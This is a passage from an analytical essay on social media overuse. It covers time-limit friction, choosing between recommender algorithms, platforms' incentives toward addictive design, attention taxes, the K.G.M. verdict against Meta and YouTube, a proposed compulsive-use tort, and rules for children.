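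A delay should help if temptation comes mainly from what is available right now. Someone choosing videos to watch in 20 minutes is in much the same position as she was in the morning. Bao estimates that temptation lasts 11.2 minutes on average, which suggests roughly how long the wait should be. Suppose a user wants another half-hour, and everything she could watch in the next 11.2 minutes tempts her. If she can start at once, temptation covers 37 per cent of the half-hour. A two-minute wait reduces this to 31 per cent, a five-minute wait to 21 per cent and a 20-minute wait to zero. But Bao studied people who pay for serial dramas, and temptation may fade faster or more slowly on Instagram. Allcott and colleagues say the right amount of friction is an open question, and their brief gives no results by length of delay.

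A delay that is too short could be worse than none. Suppose a user reaches her limit on five evenings a week. On four of them, continuing would cost her $0.30 each time, judged by her plan. On the fifth, she has a good reason to continue, and doing so is worth $1 to her. A short delay costs her $0.05 in annoyance and leaves the temptation intact, while a long one costs $0.20 and gives the temptation time to fade.

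| Version of the limit | Evenings she extends it | Value to her over the week |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate extension | 5 | −$0.20 |
| Short wait | 5 | −$0.45 |
| Long wait | 1 | $0.80 |
| No extension | 0 | $0 |

The long wait does best here only because her good reason is not urgent. If she needed to check a train time, a 20-minute wait might be as bad as a complete block.

Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, which most people already have, let users override a limit immediately. Apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen instead add a brief pause before another app opens.

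### Why naive users ask for too little help

A user who foresees only part of her temptation underestimates the value of a limit by an even larger proportion, because the loss grows with the square of the temptation. Participants in the 2020 experiment foresaw about $0.82 of their $1.09-per-hour temptation. Removing it was worth about $0.22 a day to them, but someone who expected a temptation of $0.82 would put the benefit at only about $0.12. A user who foresees half of her temptation sees a quarter of the benefit, and may reasonably decide that changing her settings isn't worth the effort.

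Participants valued the limits at about $0.20 a day, perhaps because they had already tried them. This is a good argument for getting people to try limits. Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require platforms and phone makers to prompt users regularly to consider a limit, or to set a default limit that users can change or switch off.

The evidence for prompting users to set limits is stronger than the evidence for default limits. Most participants set a limit after researchers guided them through it, whereas few people use the hard-to-find tools on their phones. But a default limit would also interrupt people who are content with their phone use, as many participants were. It would reach naive users, who would never have set a limit themselves, but they would have the least patience with it because they don't think they need one.

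### Choosing a different recommender

A user could switch to another recommender system instead of limiting her time on a feed. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues have proposed "middleware", which would let people use a large platform with a recommender system of their choice. The social network Bluesky already lets users subscribe to different feeds.

This helps only if people can recognise a better recommender. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether 284 people in the United States could do so. Participants chose from lists of ten lotteries that could pay $0, $5 or $10, ranked by one of two algorithms. They made ten choices with each algorithm, knowing them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". One ranked the lotteries by their value to each participant, given that person's attitude to risk. The other also took account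 of the expected cost to an imaginary platform, so it favoured lotteries that suited the participant's taste for risk but paid less on average.

People chose lotteries worth $0.57 less to them per round with the platform's algorithm than with one that served their interests. They adapted to the platform's algorithm, taking its top-ranked lottery only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the other algorithm. But they spent about 18 seconds on each choice with either one.

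Each participant then received $1 to spend on influencing which algorithm she would have for the last ten rounds. An even chance of either was free, and each percentage point beyond that cost two cents. On average, people paid $0.14 to raise their chance of getting the better algorithm by 7 percentage points. Only one of the ten rounds counted towards the bonus, so at $0.57 per round, this increase was worth about $0.04.

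The participants therefore didn't undervalue the better algorithm. At these prices, anyone who cared only about money should have paid nothing. More worryingly, payments had little to do with how much a person stood to gain. The gain, the time saved, the order of the algorithms and attitudes to risk together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in payments. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

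Lotteries are a poor model of temptation, so these difficulties would remain even if everyone had perfect self-control. Naivete adds to them. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, suppose a user chooses between two feeds. On the tempting feed, p is 0.8 and each item she wants is worth 1.5. On the calmer one, p is 0.1 and each item she wants is worth 1.4. As before, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The tempting feed gives her a utility of 1 and the calmer one gives her about 3.9. But if she believes p is 0.1 on both, she expects 4.9 from the tempting feed and chooses it. A platform that offers both feeds therefore can't assume the more popular one is better for its users.

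### When would a calmer feed pay?

Platforms can make the correction even for users who never change a setting, but they have to want to do so. The existing estimates cover whole apps, so they are more informative about defaults that make it easier to stop, such as turning autoplay off at night, than about which posts to rank lower.

An advertising platform loses money when its users stop overusing it. Time limits reduced use by 16 per cent in the 2020 experiment, and the model's long-run figure is 31 per cent. If revenue is proportional to time spent, users would have to stay 19 per cent longer to offset the smaller reduction, or 45 per cent longer to offset the larger one. If 2 per cent of users now leave each month, that rate would have to fall to about 1.7 per cent in the first case, or 1.4 per cent in the second, for the platform to break even.

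A platform could gain from making the correction itself if many people quit because they regret the time they spend. But managers would see the fall in viewing within days and might have to wait years for the gain in retention. A calmer feed also weakens the habit that brings people back, and users with time limits spent about half of the time they saved on other apps. A platform that acted alone could therefore lose much of its advertising revenue to its rivals. A rule that applied to all platforms would reduce this risk.

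Some improvements to feeds reduce viewing time very little, as Stray and colleagues found when they reduced political hostility. It is harder to persuade a platform to correct for overuse, because the correction is partly meant to reduce viewing.

Subscriptions improve the incentive, because a subscriber pays the same whether she watches for one hour or four. But the company still needs her to renew, so it may encourage heavy viewing if heavy viewers renew more often. Netflix charges a subscription and still plays the next episode automatically. The short-drama platform that Bao studied has a worse incentive, because viewers buy credit and every unplanned episode uses some of it.

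Bhargava (2023), in *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging*, modelled what happens when a free platform faces a rival that charges a fee and avoids addictive design. A share κ of users respond to more addictive design by spending more time on the free platform, and it puts off the rest. The platform chooses a level of addictiveness, a, that balances higher revenue per user against the loss of users. When its content is good enough to keep everyone if it has no rival, it chooses

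without a rival: a = Q / (δ(1 − κ))

with a rival: a = λ(1 + κ) / (1 − κ)

where Q is the value of the content, δ is the strength of users' dislike of addictive design, and λ is the difficulty of making money from it.

Bhargava concludes that competition makes the free platform less addictive, but the formulas support this only when content is valuable enough. With κ at 0.2 and λ and δ at 1, a rival's arrival lowers addictiveness, a, from 2.5 to 1.5 if content value, Q, is 2, but raises it from 1.25 to 1.5 if Q is 1. A platform with excellent content and no competitors can be very addictive and still keep everyone, so a rival forces it to become less addictive. A platform with weaker content already limits its addictiveness to keep users who dislike addictive design, and it has less reason to do so once some of them have left for the rival.

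In this example the free platform keeps 60 per cent of users. If people want to be where most others are, its lead makes it harder for the rival to compete. The model doesn't show whether users are better off, because it counts addictive design as a benefit to users who stay longer because of it.

### Taxes on attention and on likes

Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, propose a Pigouvian tax on the attention platforms capture, meaning a tax that makes a company pay for the harm it does to others. In one version, taken from Carnovale and Ramirez, a platform pays nothing for a user who stays below a set amount of time, and the tax rises with the user's time above that threshold. Belgroun and colleagues suggest adding a similar charge for sending too many notifications.

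A user who sleeps badly after watching videos bears most of the harm herself, yet some classify poor sleep and loss of control as externalities, along with political polarisation. Her lost sleep is an internality if she would have chosen in advance to go to bed, and neither an internality nor an externality if she knowingly accepted a tired morning for a good film. A tax based on all the tiredness that videos cause would charge platforms for tiredness that users had already taken into account.

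A time threshold does not identify overuse either. A tax that starts after two hours a day would fall on a man who happily watches chess for four hours but not on a woman who meant to watch for ten minutes and stayed for 90. Without a threshold, a tax of $1.09 per hour would collect more than ten times what overuse costs people, though the government could return the revenue to users. But if the tax forced a platform to close, users could lose far more than they gained.

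Belgroun and colleagues expect that a platform might respond to the tax by no longer sending notifications to users close to the threshold, which would help, or by splitting its service into several apps to avoid the tax. They knew of no country with a tax like theirs. Uganda's 2018 social media tax fell on users, and Belgroun and colleagues describe its aim as suppressing criticism.

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, propose a tax on each like or share. In their model, people with extreme political views like and share posts more often than moderates do. When a platform gives these reactions more weight, more extreme posts rise in everyone's feed. Engagement goes up, and so do misinformation and polarisation. With a tax of τ on each reaction, the platform maximises

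total engagement − τ × number of likes and shares

and therefore gives reactions less weight. If moderates react as often as everyone else, as they may with film recommendations, giving reactions more weight reduces misinformation, and the platform needs no tax.

The proposal by Germano and colleagues is meant to protect people from the effects of other people's likes. They say it is not a "sin tax" on users. The proposal would not help someone who watches videos until two in the morning without reacting to any of them, and it might harm her if the platform replaced likes with viewing time in its ranking formula.

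Bhargava proposes a tax on hours of use that would fund vouchers for subscription fees. If every user spent 60 hours a month on a platform and the tax was $0.05 per hour, each would get a $3 voucher. The vouchers would help rivals that charge fees compete, and nobody would have to judge content. But the tax would apply equally to wanted and unwanted hours. Naive users might also leave their vouchers unspent, since they see no problem with the free platform.

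### The K.G.M. verdict and the proposed tort

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. By her account, she had been hooked on social media since childhood, and it had made her existing mental health problems worse. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge denied the other two companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July.

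The case was the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach trial. By late October, Meta and Snap faced another jury over alleged harm to teenagers, as reported in Euronews' *Meta and Snap in court again over social media's harms* (2026). The plaintiffs blame features such as endless scrolling, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction claims*.

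Lawyers in these cases focus on design partly because of Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. K.G.M.'s lawyers argued that features such as autoplay could lead to longer and less intentional use.

Internality estimates were of little use in K.G.M.'s case. The jury had to decide whether negligence had harmed her, not how long she would have chosen in advance to spend on Instagram. We can't use an average loss of $80 a year among adults to judge whether $6 million is the right sum for a woman harmed as a child, or use her award to estimate the cost of ordinary overuse.

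*To Fix Social Media, Make Companies Pay the Price of Compulsive Use* (Davis, 2026) proposes a law that would cover much more ordinary cases. Davis, a public interest lawyer, argues that existing law does not address the most common harms, such as wasted time and poor concentration. The proposal would make compulsive use a tort, a civil wrong that people can sue over. A user would have to show that her use seriously interfered with her life and that she found it hard to cut down even though she wanted to. If one of the largest platforms had failed to take reasonable care to prevent this, it would owe her a fixed sum.

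This is close to the definition of an internality, and the 2020 experiment could help set the award. The average participant overused the apps by 48 minutes a day. Since the loss grows with the square of overuse, someone who overused them by 100 minutes a day would lose about four times as much, or roughly $350 a year. If ten million people were each awarded that amount, platforms would owe $3.5 billion for each year of overuse. The estimate leaves out lasting harm to health, so it is better suited to setting a minimum than the whole award.

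Davis prefers a general duty of care to a ban on particular features, because companies could replace a banned feature with a similar one. Another reason to judge platforms by results is that well-meant features can backfire, as the sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform did. But the requirement that a user wants to cut down would exclude people too naive to see a problem, and many children.

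Davis also argues that the tort would not restrict users' freedom, because it only gives them a right to compensation. This is true of the law itself, but a platform that feared large damages would probably change its feed for everyone, including people who were happy with it.

Free-speech law may limit how far American courts and legislatures can go. Davis expects the tort to survive a First Amendment challenge because it treats platforms as product designers, not publishers. This argument is easier to make for autoplay than for ranking, since choosing which posts to show resembles an editor's work. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated feeds that apply a platform's own content standards as expression. It did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are expression too. A platform that ranked purely by revealed engagement might therefore have a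 weaker free-speech defence than one that promoted posts it considered worthwhile.

### Rules for children

New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 regulates ranking directly by barring platforms from showing algorithmically curated feeds to people under 18 without a parent's consent. Australia passed a law the same year to keep under-16s off major platforms. As Allcott and colleagues note, the European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the EU's Digital Services Act.

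The estimates from 2020 do not directly support either age rule, because no one under 18 took part. They would count against a ban for adults, who seem to gain much more from social media than they lose through overuse. Allcott and colleagues are unsure whether young people would be better off with no social media than with unregulated use. A ban could push young people towards less regulated sites. New York's approach keeps more of the benefits and lets parents decide, but an uncurated feed may be less interesting as well as less tempting.

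The fear of missing out that Bursztyn and colleagues found among college students is a better argument for age limits, because they apply to a whole age group. Parents may have a similar problem with phones, because a child without one can miss out on what her friends are doing. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when most are about 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same grade and school have signed.

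School phone rules also apply to a whole group of friends at once, and they don't cover evenings or weekends. By May 2026, at least 37 American states and Washington, D.C., had adopted laws or policies restricting students' phones.

### How could a court test for addictive design?

Whoever makes the correction has to distinguish features that users enjoy from features they would reject if asked beforehand. Both kinds increase viewing, so evidence that autoplay lengthens sessions can't settle a case. An internal email in which a manager celebrates longer sessions can't settle it either, because the manager would have been just as pleased if people had watched longer because they loved the programmes.

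A regulator could adapt the morning-and-night choice between two feeds to test a single feature. Researchers would switch autoplay on and off in alternating fortnights for several thousand adults, then show each person how the setting had changed her viewing and bedtime. One morning, participants would choose a setting for the following month, with small payments attached to each option, and the researchers would carry out the choices. If people gave up money to have autoplay off but would pay late at night to turn it back on, that would be good evidence that autoplay is addictive.

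The average answer would not be enough to decide on a remedy. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 300 would pay $2 a month to remove autoplay and 700 would pay $1 a month to keep it. Banning it would be worth $600 a month to the first group and cost the second group $700. An off switch that stayed off until morning could provide most of the $600 while taking almost nothing from the other users. Davis's proposal draws on product liability law, where the test is whether a company could have chosen a safer design without losing more in usefulness than it gained in safety. Adding the switch would pass that test here, although removing autoplay would not. A court could therefore fault the platform for leaving out the switch, even though most users like autoplay.

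When a feature connects friends, researchers need to ask about more than the user's own account. A user might keep up an app's daily streaks only because her friends would be hurt if she broke them. Researchers could ask what she would pay to remove streaks from her own account, and then from everyone's. If she would pay only to remove them from everyone's, the main problem is an externality, and a personal off switch won't solve it.

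Platforms already run experiments on how features affect use, so they would mainly need to add the choice made in advance. They shouldn't write the questions themselves, because a company could describe autoplay as a convenience and get the answer it wanted. Allcott and colleagues want independent researchers to have better access to platforms' data, possibly through laws that require it. A regulator could go further and let outside researchers design the test for the platform to run.

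This test would not work for children, since a 12-year-old's choice for next month may be no wiser than her choice tonight. A court could instead ask young adults which features they wish someone had switched off when they were 12. They might misremember, or blame an app for an unhappy year that had other causes, so the court would also need evidence of how those features affected children at the time.
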